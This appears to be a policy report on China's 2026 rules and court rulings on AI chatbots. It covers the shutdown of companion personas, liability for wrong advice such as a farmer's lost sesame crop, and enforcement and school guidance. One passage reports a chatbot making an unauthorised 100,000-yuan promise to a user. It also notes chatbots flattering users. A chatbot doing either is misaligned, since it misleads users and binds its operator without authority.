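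Not everyone who complained was emotionally attached. A writer in Tianjin had used Doubao's agents to work out dialogue and plots for her own characters. She joined other users in an online protest on 1 August. Stanciuc reports that some people also suspected the government's real motive was to raise the birth rate.

These accounts show that the shutdown hurt some people, but not how many or for how long. Grieving users are more likely to post about it and agree to an interview than users who weren't upset. None of the reports followed users long enough to show whether they spent the extra time with friends.

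### Moving to other apps

Doubao told users that they could create new agents on Maoxiang, but they couldn't transfer their old ones because the two apps' servers aren't connected. The notice offered only screenshots and exported text for saving old conversations. The Tianjin writer tried Maoxiang but soon gave up because it had adverts and its characters slipped out of their roles. Doubao's notice also set 15 October as the last day for viewing or recovering the old data in the app. If the feature returned after that, people would have to rebuild their companions from whatever they had saved.

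Several other chatbot services reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen within a week of the shutdown, according to Sixth Tone. They gave no figures, and companies have a reason to advertise growth. Still, together with the interviews, these reports are decent evidence that some people switched. The interviewees who described trying a replacement were all disappointed with it.

Doubao's traffic doesn't show how many users left. Users spent less time on the app on average in September than in the previous quarter. That might be because people who had talked to personas for hours left, but it might also be because newer users ask only an occasional question, or because the school holidays ended.

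Users who move to another app could end up better or worse protected. People's Daily Overseas Edition found that the companion apps EVE and MoMood now required adults to enter their name, ID number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some services locked minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. A teenager who moved to one of these services would face stricter controls than on an app that only asks users to state their age. But Just Security warns that users may also move to smaller apps that delay complying, which regulators would find harder to monitor.

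### Protection and abrupt removal

Supporters of the rules point to the number of children affected. Zhejiang Daily's *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026) cites a Wenzhou hospital's survey of more than 40,000 pupils, which found that about 13 percent used AI so much that it disrupted their normal lives. If that is even roughly right, many children need protection. But the figure covers overuse of AI in general, so it supports safeguards on ordinary chatbots more than it supports removing personas.

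Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that AI companions that always say what people want to hear will eventually make them lonelier. He expects China to regulate companions rather than ban them completely, much as it came to tolerate video games. Banning virtual partners for minors is easier to defend than withdrawing them from everyone, because children have less experience of real relationships to compare a chatbot with, and losing a product they shouldn't have had does less harm if it happens early.

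Critics of the shutdown mostly object to how the companies did it. Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should help users save memories, move their characters and mourn. The Measures do little to require this. Article 20 requires companies to announce a closure in advance if they can, but sets no minimum notice. Article 10 requires them to specify safety requirements for every stage of a service, including its termination, but doesn't list any. So although a company must intervene when a user is in crisis, it can shut down that user's main source of comfort with a few days' notice.

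The companies could have closed personas to minors at once and given adults more time. That would have required reliable age checks, which they would have needed anyway to keep offering the feature lawfully. Dong and Wang would go further and consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection, instead of relying on a single criterion. This could cover an adult who is clearly vulnerable, like the woman attached to a copy of her ex-boyfriend, but it would require companies to collect or infer very sensitive information. Xin Yanyan, who supports the rules, writes in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026) that regulators still need to define how far platforms may intervene while respecting users' autonomy.

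The larger problem is that the withdrawal did not affect general-purpose chat. A lonely 12-year-old who lost a persona in July could open the same app the next day and confide in the standard assistant, which might be just as patient and agreeable. Those conversations would probably be less absorbing without a character and a backstory, so the withdrawal may have reduced the strongest attachments. But it did not address flattery, the feature with the clearest experimental evidence of harm.

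Yao argues that pop-ups and a mode for minors don't prove that a company has done its duty. He thinks regulators should also ask whether the design encourages people to keep talking and become more dependent, and whether the company acts when it finds a risk. Regulators could ask those questions about plain Doubao as easily as about a virtual boyfriend, if they decided that Article 2 covers Doubao.

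## Who pays when AI advice causes a loss?

The user usually bears the loss. The Measures don't require a chatbot's advice to be right, so anyone who loses money by following it has to rely on ordinary civil law. Chinese courts generally apply fault-based liability to such claims, which means a company pays only if it breached a duty of care. A court in Hangzhou took this approach in what Chinese media called the country's first case on AI hallucination. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court confirmed fault-based liability as the default for AI disputes nationwide.

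### The Hangzhou ruling

The plaintiff was Liang, whose chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong about a university. The fullest account of the case is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) in People's Court Daily, the Supreme People's Court's newspaper.

The exchange took place on 29 June 2025. The chatbot admitted its mistake only after Liang supplied the university's official admissions information, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, and claimed that because of the error he had missed a chance to apply and had incurred expenses checking the facts and pursuing the company. He asked for 9,999 yuan, possibly because Chinese courts charge a flat 50 yuan for property claims of up to 10,000 yuan.

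The court rejected his claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the decision to December 2025, but Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG gives January 2026, when the Chinese press reported it. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

The promise of 100,000 yuan did not bind the company, for four reasons. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't make a commitment of its own or act as the company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to set or communicate terms, and had never indicated that it would honour whatever it generated. Finally, Liang had no good reason, based on social convention or business practice, to rely on a randomly generated offer.

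That reasoning may not protect every company with a chatbot. If a shop uses its chatbot to tell customers its refund terms, a court could more easily hold the shop to what the chatbot says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

### A service or a product?

The classification of chatbots matters because a manufacturer in China has to pay for damage from a defective product even if it was careful. The Hangzhou court decided that a chatbot is a service, so this rule didn't apply. People's Court Daily lists its reasons:

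- A general-purpose chatbot has no specific use and no workable quality standard that an inspector could apply.
- The information it generates isn't usually highly dangerous in itself.
- The company can't sufficiently foresee or control what the model will generate.
- Liability without fault could overburden companies and hold back the industry.

The first reason is strong for a general chatbot but weaker for a specialist tool such as Xiong'an's farming chatbot. Even a general chatbot has a clear standard to meet when it recommends a herbicide, because the label lists the approved crops. The third reason is less convincing, because manufacturers can't foresee every defect either, and a common argument for making them pay anyway is that they can spread the cost across all their customers.

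After settling on a fault standard, the court described three duties. A company must strictly screen out content that the law bans. It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give a direct and immediate warning in particular situations where major interests are at stake. It must also take industry-standard measures to make answers more accurate.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in a comment published with the report that these duties differ in strictness. If a chatbot generates banned content, the output itself proves a breach. For accuracy, the company only has to make a reasonable effort, so a wrong answer doesn't prove fault. The court found that the company in Liang's case had done enough by putting notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model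 looks up documents before answering.

Liang would probably have lost even if the court had treated the chatbot as a product, because product liability also requires damage and causation. He had no evidence that he had missed an application or suffered any other loss, and the court found that the wrong information hadn't materially affected his decisions. The ruling is therefore a poor test of what should happen when someone follows bad advice and suffers a loss as a result.

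A 2026 dispute is closer to that situation, because wrong guidance from Doubao cost a user about 600 yuan. With a definite loss, the user would avoid one of the weaknesses in Liang's case but would still have to show that ByteDance was at fault. Many people would give up before doing so because the sum is so small.

### The Court Opinions

The Hangzhou ruling is one trial court's decision and doesn't bind other Chinese courts, although Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes it as a precedent. The Court Opinions of 7 September carry much more weight. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that they are a judicial policy document rather than a law or a formal judicial interpretation. They don't create new law, but they guide courts at every level in applying the Civil Code and other existing laws, and have considerable authority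 in practice. They took effect on the day the Supreme People's Court issued them. Companies have no direct duties under them, but can expect judges to follow them.

The Chinese text is in the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). It has 24 articles. Articles 1 and 2 set out principles, Articles 3 to 11 cover harm to people's rights, and Articles 12 to 16 cover intellectual property. Articles 17 to 20 cover evidence, procedure and crime, and Articles 21 to 24 cover the courts' own work.

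Article 3, which matters most for bad advice, makes liability depend on fault unless a law specifically provides otherwise. To judge fault, courts should consider how people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, what harm it could do, and what the company did and could have done to prevent that harm. Under Article 2, courts should also distinguish between general-purpose and specialised models when dividing responsibility.

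The table sets out the rules closest to overreliance. Those on consumers and vehicles come from CCTV's summary, *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026).

| Situation | Rule | Use to someone who followed bad advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI output violates a person's reputation, privacy or similar rights | The provider is liable if it doesn't act promptly after a notice | None, unless the output also violated those rights |
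| A seller uses AI to impersonate a celebrity fraudulently | Buyers can claim punitive damages | None |
| A business uses an algorithm to charge customers unreasonably different prices | The business is liable for the harm | None |
| A car company misleads buyers about self-driving or driver-assistance features | Buyers can claim compensation | None for chatbot users, though general law also bans false advertising |
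| Any other harm, if no law sets a stricter rule | The company is liable if it was at fault | This is the rule a claim would depend on |

Under Article 7 of the Chinese text, a company's duty to act after a notice covers only content that infringes personality rights, such as reputation and privacy. Xinhua's English-language *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) describes the duty more broadly, as covering content that infringes "a person's rights". The person complaining must identify themselves and supply preliminary evidence. If a chatbot falsely describes a teacher as a convicted thief, she can notify the company and sue if it does nothing. A farmer who loses a crop after following a chatbot's advice has no equivalent right.

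Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's research office, defended the rule at the press conference. He said companies can't predict every prompt or check so many answers in advance, but can act once someone tells them about a problem, according to CCTV's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (2026). Waiting for notice works reasonably well for defamation, where the harm grows as more people see the statement, but it doesn't work for a spraying plan, because the first sign of a problem may be a dead field.

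Jiang Peishan (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”*, reports that the court's adjudication committee did not rule out holding a company liable without a notice when the infringement is obvious. The basis would be Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which covers online services that know, or should know, that a user is violating someone's rights. Jiang also mentions a second hallucination case, in which the AI invented criminal charges and the court did hold the provider liable. So far, Chinese law seems to protect people more when a chatbot makes false claims about them than when it gives them false information.

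### The user's responsibility

The Court Opinions hold users responsible for harm they cause others by using AI. A user who deliberately prompts a chatbot to produce defamatory content is liable for it. For less deliberate harm, courts should consider under Article 3 how far the user could foresee and control the harm. If Wu's drone had also sprayed a neighbour's sesame, the neighbour could have sued Wu, and following the chatbot's advice would have been a weak defence.

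Zhao reports that courts also require anyone who prepares filings with AI to verify the laws and cases it cites, disclose that they used it, and take responsibility for the result. The verification requirement is reasonable because a lawyer can look up a case in a few minutes.

How much checking to expect from an ordinary user is harder to decide. In a comment alongside the case report, Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, wrote that chatbots are aids for writing and finding information, and that people should check their answers against several sources and not treat them as authorities or let them make decisions. This was advice to the public rather than part of the judgment, but it suggests how a judge might view someone who followed a chatbot's plan without checking it.

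Zhou was more protective when he spoke about consumers' rights. "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception," he said, according to Xinhua. A chatbot company usually doesn't mean to deceive anyone, but one wrong herbicide in a fluent spraying plan may be just as hard for the user to spot as a deliberate trick.

### Could the farmer win?

When Lizhi's report ran, Wu had complained to customer service and was waiting for an answer. It is unclear whether he later sued, so the rest of this part analyzes how a claim might go. The usual time limit for suing is three years, so he would have until July 2029. He sprayed before the Court Opinions came out, but that wouldn't matter much because the fault rule was already in the Civil Code.

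On loss, Wu has a much better case than Liang. The Hangzhou court treated Liang's claim as purely economic and said that such a loss doesn't by itself make the defendant's conduct unlawful. Wu lost growing plants, which are property, and the law protects property more strongly. He would still need evidence of the field's usual yield and the price of sesame, because the reported 150,000 yuan looks like a rough estimate. If he replanted, the court would deduct what he earned from the new crop.

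To prove causation, the farmer can produce the conversation, which includes the plan and its date, and point out that the seedlings were dying by the next day. He would also have to show that he used the recommended products at the recommended doses, and that fomesafen did the damage. A laboratory test of the plants or soil would have been the best evidence, but he may no longer be able to get one. Under Article 17, courts are to guide parties on what evidence to produce and use experts on technical questions, which would help a farmer without much money for lawyers.

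The company could argue that Wu caused the loss himself by choosing to spray, but that argument seems weak because he had asked for a plan to spray his sesame and followed it. Liang, by contrast, discovered the error before he acted on it.

**Fault** would be the hardest part. The company would point to its line of small print and its search tools, much as the defendant in Hangzhou did. Wu's best reply is that a herbicide mistake on 150 mu of crops threatens a major interest, so the company should have warned him directly and immediately. Software can easily recognise a question about pesticides, and adding a warning costs almost nothing. But the Hangzhou court accepted general notices in a case about choosing a university, which is also a major decision.

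Wu could also argue that the company should have checked its recommendations against the official pesticide register, which lists the crops each product is approved for. Under Article 3, a court can consider whether such a check was technically possible. But the Hangzhou standard refers to measures common in the industry. If no general-purpose chatbot makes this check, the omission may not count as fault, so a whole industry could escape liability for neglecting a cheap precaution.

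A second farmer with the same problem might have a stronger case. After the publicity in August, a company that knew its chatbot had recommended fomesafen for sesame could hardly argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

The Civil Code lets a court reduce compensation when the victim was partly to blame. China's pesticide regulations require users to follow the label, including its list of crops. If Wu's fomesafen was labelled for soybeans, he broke that rule. He also sprayed the whole field without first testing the herbicide on a strip. A court might hold him responsible for most or all of the loss. The same regulations require dealers to explain what a product is for, so whoever sold Wu the herbicide might have to cover part of the loss.

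If a court valued the crop at 150,000 yuan and put 30 percent of the blame on the company, Wu would receive 45,000 yuan. If he had a one-in-five chance of that result, his claim would be worth about 9,000 yuan before he paid a lawyer and an expert. The court fee would be about 3,300 yuan, though a losing defendant would normally pay some or all of it. The percentages are only illustrative, but a farmer with a real loss might reasonably decide that a claim like this isn't worth bringing.

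A claim for breach of contract would avoid some of these problems but create others. The user agreement probably doesn't promise accurate answers, and may well exclude liability. Under the Civil Code, a company can't exclude liability for property damage it caused through gross negligence, but Wu would have to prove more than ordinary carelessness. Consumer law doesn't fit well either, because it mainly protects people who buy things for daily life. It also covers farmers who buy supplies for production, but that would help Wu more against the herbicide dealer than against the chatbot company.

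### Should companies pay without fault?

The main objection to the present rule is that when a careful company's chatbot makes a mistake, the loss falls on the people least able to absorb it. A chatbot will sometimes recommend the wrong herbicide even if the company does everything the industry normally does. The user then bears the whole loss, while the company still benefits from the chatbot's popularity.

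Fault is also hard to prove from outside the company. Cheng Zijiao (2026), in the Beijing News commentary *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, points out that developers hold the algorithms and platforms hold the operating data, while victims often have neither. The Court Opinions offer a partial remedy. If a company refuses without good reason to hand over records, the court may accept the other side's claim that the records would have harmed the company's case. Wu could use this to find out whether his plan came from a web page or from the model, but he would first have to file a lawsuit and know which records to ask for.

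Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, supports the Court Opinions but writes in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) that the standard for determining fault still needs to be more workable. Until courts decide more cases, farmers and companies can't know whether a line of small print is enough.

The official defence of the fault rule is that heavier liability would discourage innovation while the industry is young. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua, said the rule keeps courts from imposing liability indiscriminately, according to China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026). The courts had taken this position before September. Dang (2026), in *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care*, reports that the Supreme People's Court spoke in its March annual report of allowing a "margin for error" in technological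 innovation. Cheng adds that strict liability would hurt small developers and open-source projects before the biggest companies.

How much strict liability would discourage companies from letting chatbots give advice depends on how often that advice causes serious losses, and nobody has published that rate. If one pesticide answer in 10,000 destroyed a crop like Wu's, full compensation would cost an average of 15 yuan per answer. No company could afford that for a free chatbot, and companies would probably stop their chatbots from answering such questions. At one in a million, the cost would be 0.15 yuan per answer, which a large company could absorb.

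Farmers already bear the losses from wrong answers when companies don't pay for them, so making companies pay would shift those losses without increasing the total. If the losses exceed the value of the good answers, it would be better for companies to stop giving the advice. But a company earns little from a free answer that saves a farmer's crop, so if it had to pay for every failure, it might refuse to discuss pesticides even when its advice did more good than harm overall. This is a better argument for the fault rule than a general appeal to innovation, and it applies most strongly to free services.

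It applies less to companies that sell advice in a single field, because they can charge for the risk and test their product against a known standard. Sun Haoliang, who teaches law in Xi'an, makes a different distinction in *规则转译* (2026). He writes that product liability covers AI in physical products such as self-driving cars, which can directly injure people or damage property, whereas generative AI mainly outputs information. Wu's case shows the weakness of that distinction. If an AI-controlled drone had chosen the herbicide, he might have had a product liability claim. Because a chatbot chose it and he loaded the tank, he has to prove fault, even though the same software error would have killed the crop in both cases.

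Courts elsewhere have been more willing to treat AI output as the company's own. In June 2026 a court in Munich ruled that Google can be directly liable for false AI answers in its search engine, according to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. The court distinguished these summaries from ordinary search results. A company may not have to compensate everyone who relies on an answer attributed to it, but the attribution makes it harder for the company to claim, as customer service did with Wu, that it only passes on other people's information.

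A compromise would be to presume that the company was at fault unless it proves otherwise. Wu would then not need to know how the model works, and a company that had taken sensible precautions could still win. Chinese law already treats some other kinds of harm this way, but Article 3 allows it only where a law specifically provides for it. Courts therefore can't adopt it for chatbots until the legislature makes the change, perhaps in a general AI law.

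## What else did regulators and ministries do?

Beyond the Measures and the courts, Chinese authorities mostly policed the content that AI apps produce and tried to keep children out of adult services. The CAC ran two national campaigns that included AI companions. The education ministry told schools to teach pupils not to follow AI blindly. Health rules already allowed only doctors to diagnose and prescribe. The agriculture ministry kept promoting AI to farmers and appears to have published no warning about chatbots' pesticide advice.

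Regulators and ministries took most of these steps before the international coverage of October 2026. Only one later step, a 30 November framework for schools, deals with overreliance. A newspaper's investigation of companion apps led to local enforcement, but no source describes a national rule as a response to Wu's lost sesame or to Hehe, the boy who wanted his father to chat like AI.

The table lists the main steps in order. The last two came after the October coverage.

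| Date | Step | Does it bind? | Overreliance it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Education ministry guide on pupils' use of generative AI | Guidance for schools | Wrong answers and copied homework |
| 1 January 2026 | New AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | Yes, but in general terms | Neither form directly |
| July 2026 | Rules on AI ethics and AI agents | Partly guidance | Both, in principle |
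| 20 July 2026 | CAC campaign to protect minors online | Yes, by enforcing existing rules | Emotional dependence, indirectly |
| July 2026 | Hainan drug regulator's ban on automatic AI prescribing | Yes, for drug retail in Hainan | Wrong advice |
| 2 September 2026 | CAC results from a campaign against AI misuse | Yes, by enforcing existing rules | Neither form directly |
| 15 September 2026 | CAC penalty cases, including one on AI labels | Yes | Neither form directly |
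| 23 October 2026 | State Council employment guidelines | Instructions to local governments | Neither; they concern jobs |
| 30 November 2026 | Education ministry framework for AI literacy | Instructions to local authorities and schools | Mainly wrong advice |

### Enforcement against companion apps

In April and May 2026, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily, a state-owned newspaper in Guangzhou, tested EchoMe, Zhumengdao (筑梦岛) and other companion apps. The reporters could skip the youth mode with one tap. One character said it was never too early to start a romance, even in junior secondary school. Many preset characters were sexualised, and some apps charged users to unlock intimate scenes.

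The internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district, where EchoMe's company is based, said on 28 May that it had seen the report and pressed the company to withdraw and fix the app, according to the newspaper's follow-up, *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026). EchoMe was still unavailable on 21 July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service on 21 May to make changes. Shanghai's regulator said on 26 June that it was giving human-like services more guidance. Zhumengdao, a Shanghai app, began requiring adults to verify their identity.

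When the reporters went back to a third app, 喵呜小手机, after the Measures took effect, it had added identity checks but kept many sexualised characters. One was a 16-year-old girl, and one storyline involved a romance with a younger sister.

On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month national campaign to protect minors online, which Southern Metropolis Daily described in *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026). The first phase covered AI software with harmful personas and suggestive or vulgar output, along with older problems such as pornographic comics aimed at children. The second phase covered recommendation systems, study sections and minors' modes.

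A separate campaign dealt with the misuse of AI in general. Its second phase targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), a CAC notice on the People's Daily website. By 2 September, regulators had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The CAC said that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and output.

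These totals are hard to interpret because the CAC didn't break them down by type of violation. The examples it published included accounts that used AI to impersonate public figures, and platforms whose AI personas had sexually explicit pictures, profiles or dialogue. None involved a company encouraging users to depend on a chatbot. A companion chatbot that someone used for five hours every night would not have stood out in a campaign like this if its content was polite and non-sexual.

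Part of the reason is probably that an inspector needs only a screenshot to prove that a persona is sexually explicit, but needs usage records and some knowledge of the user's life to prove that a design fosters dependence. The safety assessments under the Measures should give regulators some of those records.

Tian Feng, who heads a private research institute, gave a larger figure for personas. He told Southern Metropolis Daily that Shanghai's regulator had removed 14,000 AI agents that broke the rules, and argued that companies couldn't police everything their users built. Even if his number is right, it is small compared with the 8 million agents that Doubao alone had in 2024.

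The CAC and other agencies also penalised more than 400 apps and software kits for violations involving personal information, in a campaign that began in April, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026). The campaign was not directly connected with overreliance.

### Minors' modes

A minors' mode is a restricted version of an app. CAC guidelines from 2024 encourage phone makers, app stores and app developers to link their modes, so a parent can turn them all on at once. The July campaign checked whether a child could enter or leave the mode without verification, and whether the mode still contained harmful content or features that encourage compulsive use, such as tipping performers and voting for idols.

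Features such as tipping and voting are found mainly in live-streaming and video apps. A companion app can hold a child's attention with conversation alone, so an inspector could find neither feature and miss the reason the child keeps coming back.

EchoMe plans to introduce a stricter age check. Users would choose an age range. Anyone who chose one under 18 would go to the youth mode, and anyone claiming to be an adult would have to verify their identity. This is better than relying on children to identify themselves, because a child who lied about their age would still need an adult's documents.

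The features available in a chatbot's minors' mode matter as much as the age check. When Southern Metropolis Daily tested MoMood on 14 July, users under 18 had to enter a guardian's details and could choose only between English practice and emotional counselling, both of which the app classed as educational. A lonely 14-year-old could therefore no longer have a virtual boyfriend but could still confide in the app every evening. That may be a reasonable compromise if the counselling is good and directs children to people who can help, but the newspaper didn't test the quality of the counselling.

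### Standards still to be written

The Measures require companies to notice signs of dependence, but companies had no agreed way to measure it when the rules took effect. Zhang Linghan, who heads an institute on AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that this was the hardest part of applying the rules. There was no numerical standard for when a product induces addiction or when a user's emotions call for a person to step in.

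Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Economic Information Daily on 15 July that supporting standards were among the next steps. He also wanted supervision to be more detailed, departments to coordinate better, and companies to test their products in controlled environments called "sandboxes".

A useful standard will be difficult to write. Time spent is easy to measure, but it is a weak sign of dependence. The marketing consultant in Beijing who talks to an AI for an hour after work may be fine, while a child who chats for half that time may have stopped seeing friends. Better signs, such as neglected schoolwork or distress when the app is unavailable, mostly occur outside the app, and companies would have to analyse users' most private messages to infer them from conversations. A standard could instead prohibit specific designs, such as a character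 that pleads with the user not to leave. Inspectors could test for those without reading anyone's chats.

### Schools

The education ministry has given the most direct official advice against overreliance. Its new framework for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools became public on 30 November. Primary pupils should learn that AI can help them but can't replace their own thinking, judgement and choices, and that they shouldn't blindly follow or depend on its results, according to Cover News' *教育部：引导小学生使用人工智能时不盲目听从或依赖其结果* (2026). Junior secondary pupils should be able to weigh AI's suggestions carefully. By senior secondary school, they should understand that people must make the final decisions on important matters and take responsibility for them.

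The framework also covers how AI works. Primary pupils learn that AI needs data to learn a task, junior secondary pupils study the steps from collecting data to evaluating a model, and older pupils study how generative AI works and where it fails. The framework has 12 indicators, grouped under values, knowledge, skills and thinking, according to 法治日报's *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* (2026).

Local authorities are to include AI literacy in their evaluations of schools and pupils, and to monitor it regularly so that AI isn't misused. The framework puts no duties on chatbot companies.

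Including AI literacy in evaluations gives schools a reason to teach it, but much depends on what the evaluations test. Most of the rural secondary pupils in the 2026 survey knew that AI makes mistakes, and half accepted its answers anyway. They would do well on a test that asked whether AI can be wrong. A more revealing test would be to give pupils a fluent answer with one serious error and see whether they check it.

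The reported aims concern dependence on AI for answers and include little about dependence on it for companionship. A pupil could learn to check every fact a chatbot gives and still prefer talking with it to talking with people.

The ministry's 2025 guide on generative AI is stricter. It bans primary pupils from using open-ended content generation on their own, according to 新机测评社's *1.59亿未成年人涌入AI世界，教育部对中小学生使用AI有哪些明确禁令？* (2026). It also bars pupils of any age from copying AI output directly into homework or exams. 新机测评社 is a self-published account, but its summary matches the guide on both points.

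On a literal reading of the guide, a 10-year-old shouldn't use an ordinary chatbot like Doubao alone, with or without a custom persona, because it is a tool for open-ended generation. The Measures leave this case unclear. But teachers can't supervise children at home, and the guide doesn't require ByteDance to do so. In the 2025 survey, 60 percent of primary pupils had used AI.

Another self-published account, 调校览观, claims in *教育部《中小学生成式人工智能使用指南》三道红线，真的能挡住学生用AI抄作业吗？* (2026) that the guide is turning AI from a way to copy homework into a "whetstone" for thinking. The existing surveys can't confirm this. Sun's team questioned pupils only a few months after the guide came out, and measuring its effect would require comparable figures from before and after its release.

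### Farming

The agriculture ministry does not appear to have published a national warning about AI pesticide advice. It may have alerted provincial officials privately, but that alert would not have reached farmers who were asking a chatbot what to spray.

The closest thing to an official warning was a comment from Anhui's farm advice hotline, which 百姓关注 reported. The comment was sensible, but staff made it only when a reporter called about Wu's case. It had no legal force and may not have reached many people outside Anhui.

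Meanwhile, officials kept promoting AI. On 14 August, two weeks after Wu's story appeared, the agriculture ministry's newspaper, Farmers' Daily, published *人工智能“上新”，如何让更多农民用得上？* (2026), a commentary on getting AI to more farmers. It reported that the ministry's leaders had repeatedly discussed AI at recent meetings and made plans to speed up its use. One of its success stories was a village in Jiangsu where an AI system controls water and fertiliser on more than 800 mu of rice. According to the commentary, yields there had risen by 8 percent a year, and pesticide and fertiliser use had fallen by 15 percent.

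A system like that has little in common with the chatbot Wu used. It does a narrow job using measurements from known fields, so its owners can compare results from one season to the next. Its success is a good argument for specialist farm AI, but doesn't show that farmers can trust a general-purpose chatbot.

Specialist tools don't yet replace chatbots for many decisions. According to Xinhua's *“AI+农业”：如何从“云”上落到“地”里* (2026), Chen Guoqing, an agronomist at Shandong Agricultural University, said that many farm AI applications still offer only monitoring, identification and early warning. A farmer who has already found weeds and wants to know what to spray has to ask someone else or a chatbot.

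In the same article, Li Xiang of China Agricultural University compared AI's output to a CT scan, which a doctor can interpret but most patients can't. He suggested giving the output to agricultural technicians, service staff and people who sell farm supplies, who would then advise farmers. A technician would have had a good chance of spotting the soybean herbicide in Wu's sesame plan, which might have saved his crop. Xinhua published the article on 13 July, three days after Wu asked for his plan and before his loss made the news, so Li wasn't responding to the case.

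Li's proposal depends on having enough technicians, and he said villages were extremely short of young people who understood both technology and farming. A cheaper step would be to make the official pesticide register easy for chatbots to search. The agriculture ministry already oversees the register, so it could ask companies to check that any product their chatbots recommend is approved for the crop in question. This would catch a recommendation to use fomesafen on sesame, though it wouldn't catch every bad dose or unsafe mixture.

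### Health

Health authorities set limits on AI well before the July rules. The National Health Commission's 2022 rules for online medical services ban AI software from substituting for a doctor and ban automatically generated prescriptions. *AI可以做健康顾问，不能当主治医生* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) reports that national and local rules allow AI consultations only as an aid, with qualified staff making the final decision.

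In July 2026 Hainan's drug regulator extended this approach to pharmacies. Its measures on prescription drugs ban automatic AI prescribing and sham consultations, according to *全面禁止AI自动开方、虚假问诊！海南出台处方药零售管理新规* (2026), a notice from a county government in the province. Pharmacies have an incentive to let software approve sales in seconds, so the ban addresses businesses that use AI to avoid a doctor's check as well as patients who trust a machine too much.

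These rules leave a large gap, because they cover medical institutions and pharmacies more clearly than chatbots on patients' phones. One AI assistant handles 20 to 30 million health queries a day, according to Guangming Daily's *AI热潮下医患问诊之变与辨* (2026). China's hospitals averaged about 12.7 million patient visits a day in the first 11 months of 2025. Queries and visits aren't equivalent, since one person may ask many questions in a day, but the comparison shows how much health advice people now get outside hospitals.

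Guangming Daily describes a three-year-old boy in Zhejiang with a history of asthma. In August his mother typed his symptoms into an AI and got a diagnosis of an acute asthma attack. A doctor recommended a chest X-ray, but she refused it and took home medicine for him to inhale. Two days later he was in hospital with pneumonia.

Economic Information Daily's *AI问诊渐热 催生医疗新考题* (2026) tells almost the same story about a six-year-old girl, with the same AI diagnosis, a refused X-ray and pneumonia two days later. Each account quotes a named doctor, one in Zhejiang and the other in Beijing, so there may have been two children. But the details are so similar that counting them as two independent cases would be unwise.

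Reserving the final decision for doctors would not have prevented either outcome. The doctor suspected the right illness and recommended the right test, but the parent trusted the AI more. Yang Ye, the Beijing doctor, said parents also tend to enter symptoms that fit what they already suspect, so the AI's answer reinforces their guess. An app could counter this by asking about symptoms that point to other illnesses and by telling parents not to refuse an examination because of its answer.

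AI also prompts some people to go to hospital. People's Daily Overseas Edition reported an informal survey of 30 patients in Wuhan, in which about 60 percent had used AI for medical advice and nearly 30 percent had come that day because AI suggested it. If a rule stopped chatbots from discussing symptoms, some patients like these might not go.

Some companies offer an optional doctor's review. Guangming Daily describes a health app that identifies skin conditions from photographs and lets users ask a doctor from a top-grade hospital to check the result. In tests, the doctors agreed with the AI more than 90 percent of the time, but only 15 percent of users asked for a review.

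On 10 November, Liu Yuanli, a health policy professor at Peking Union Medical College and an adviser to the State Council, called for clear rules on what AI medical products are, how they enter the market and who is responsible for them. He would let AI explain test reports and suggest which department to visit, but leave diagnosis, prescriptions and treatment plans to doctors. His call suggests that existing rules hadn't settled these questions, and no new national health rule seems to have followed by early December.

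### AI ethics and AI agents

In July 2026, around the time the chatbot Measures took effect, China also introduced measures on AI ethics and AI agents. Sarah Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, treats the three as a group in *China's new AI rules*. She sees a common principle that AI should help people without harming, deceiving or exploiting them, and a shift from broad principles to more detailed, risk-based rules.

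Ethics review takes place before people use a system, whereas most CAC enforcement begins after something has gone wrong. Under China's general rules on science ethics, in force since December 2023, organisations that work on ethically sensitive AI must set up a review committee. Outside experts must also review certain high-risk projects, including systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health, and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety is at stake.

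The first category could include some AI companions, and the second could include a drone that chooses its own herbicide. An ordinary chatbot fits neither category very well. Zhao says the 2026 ethics guidelines set a baseline for AI development, which could help with products outside the high-risk list.

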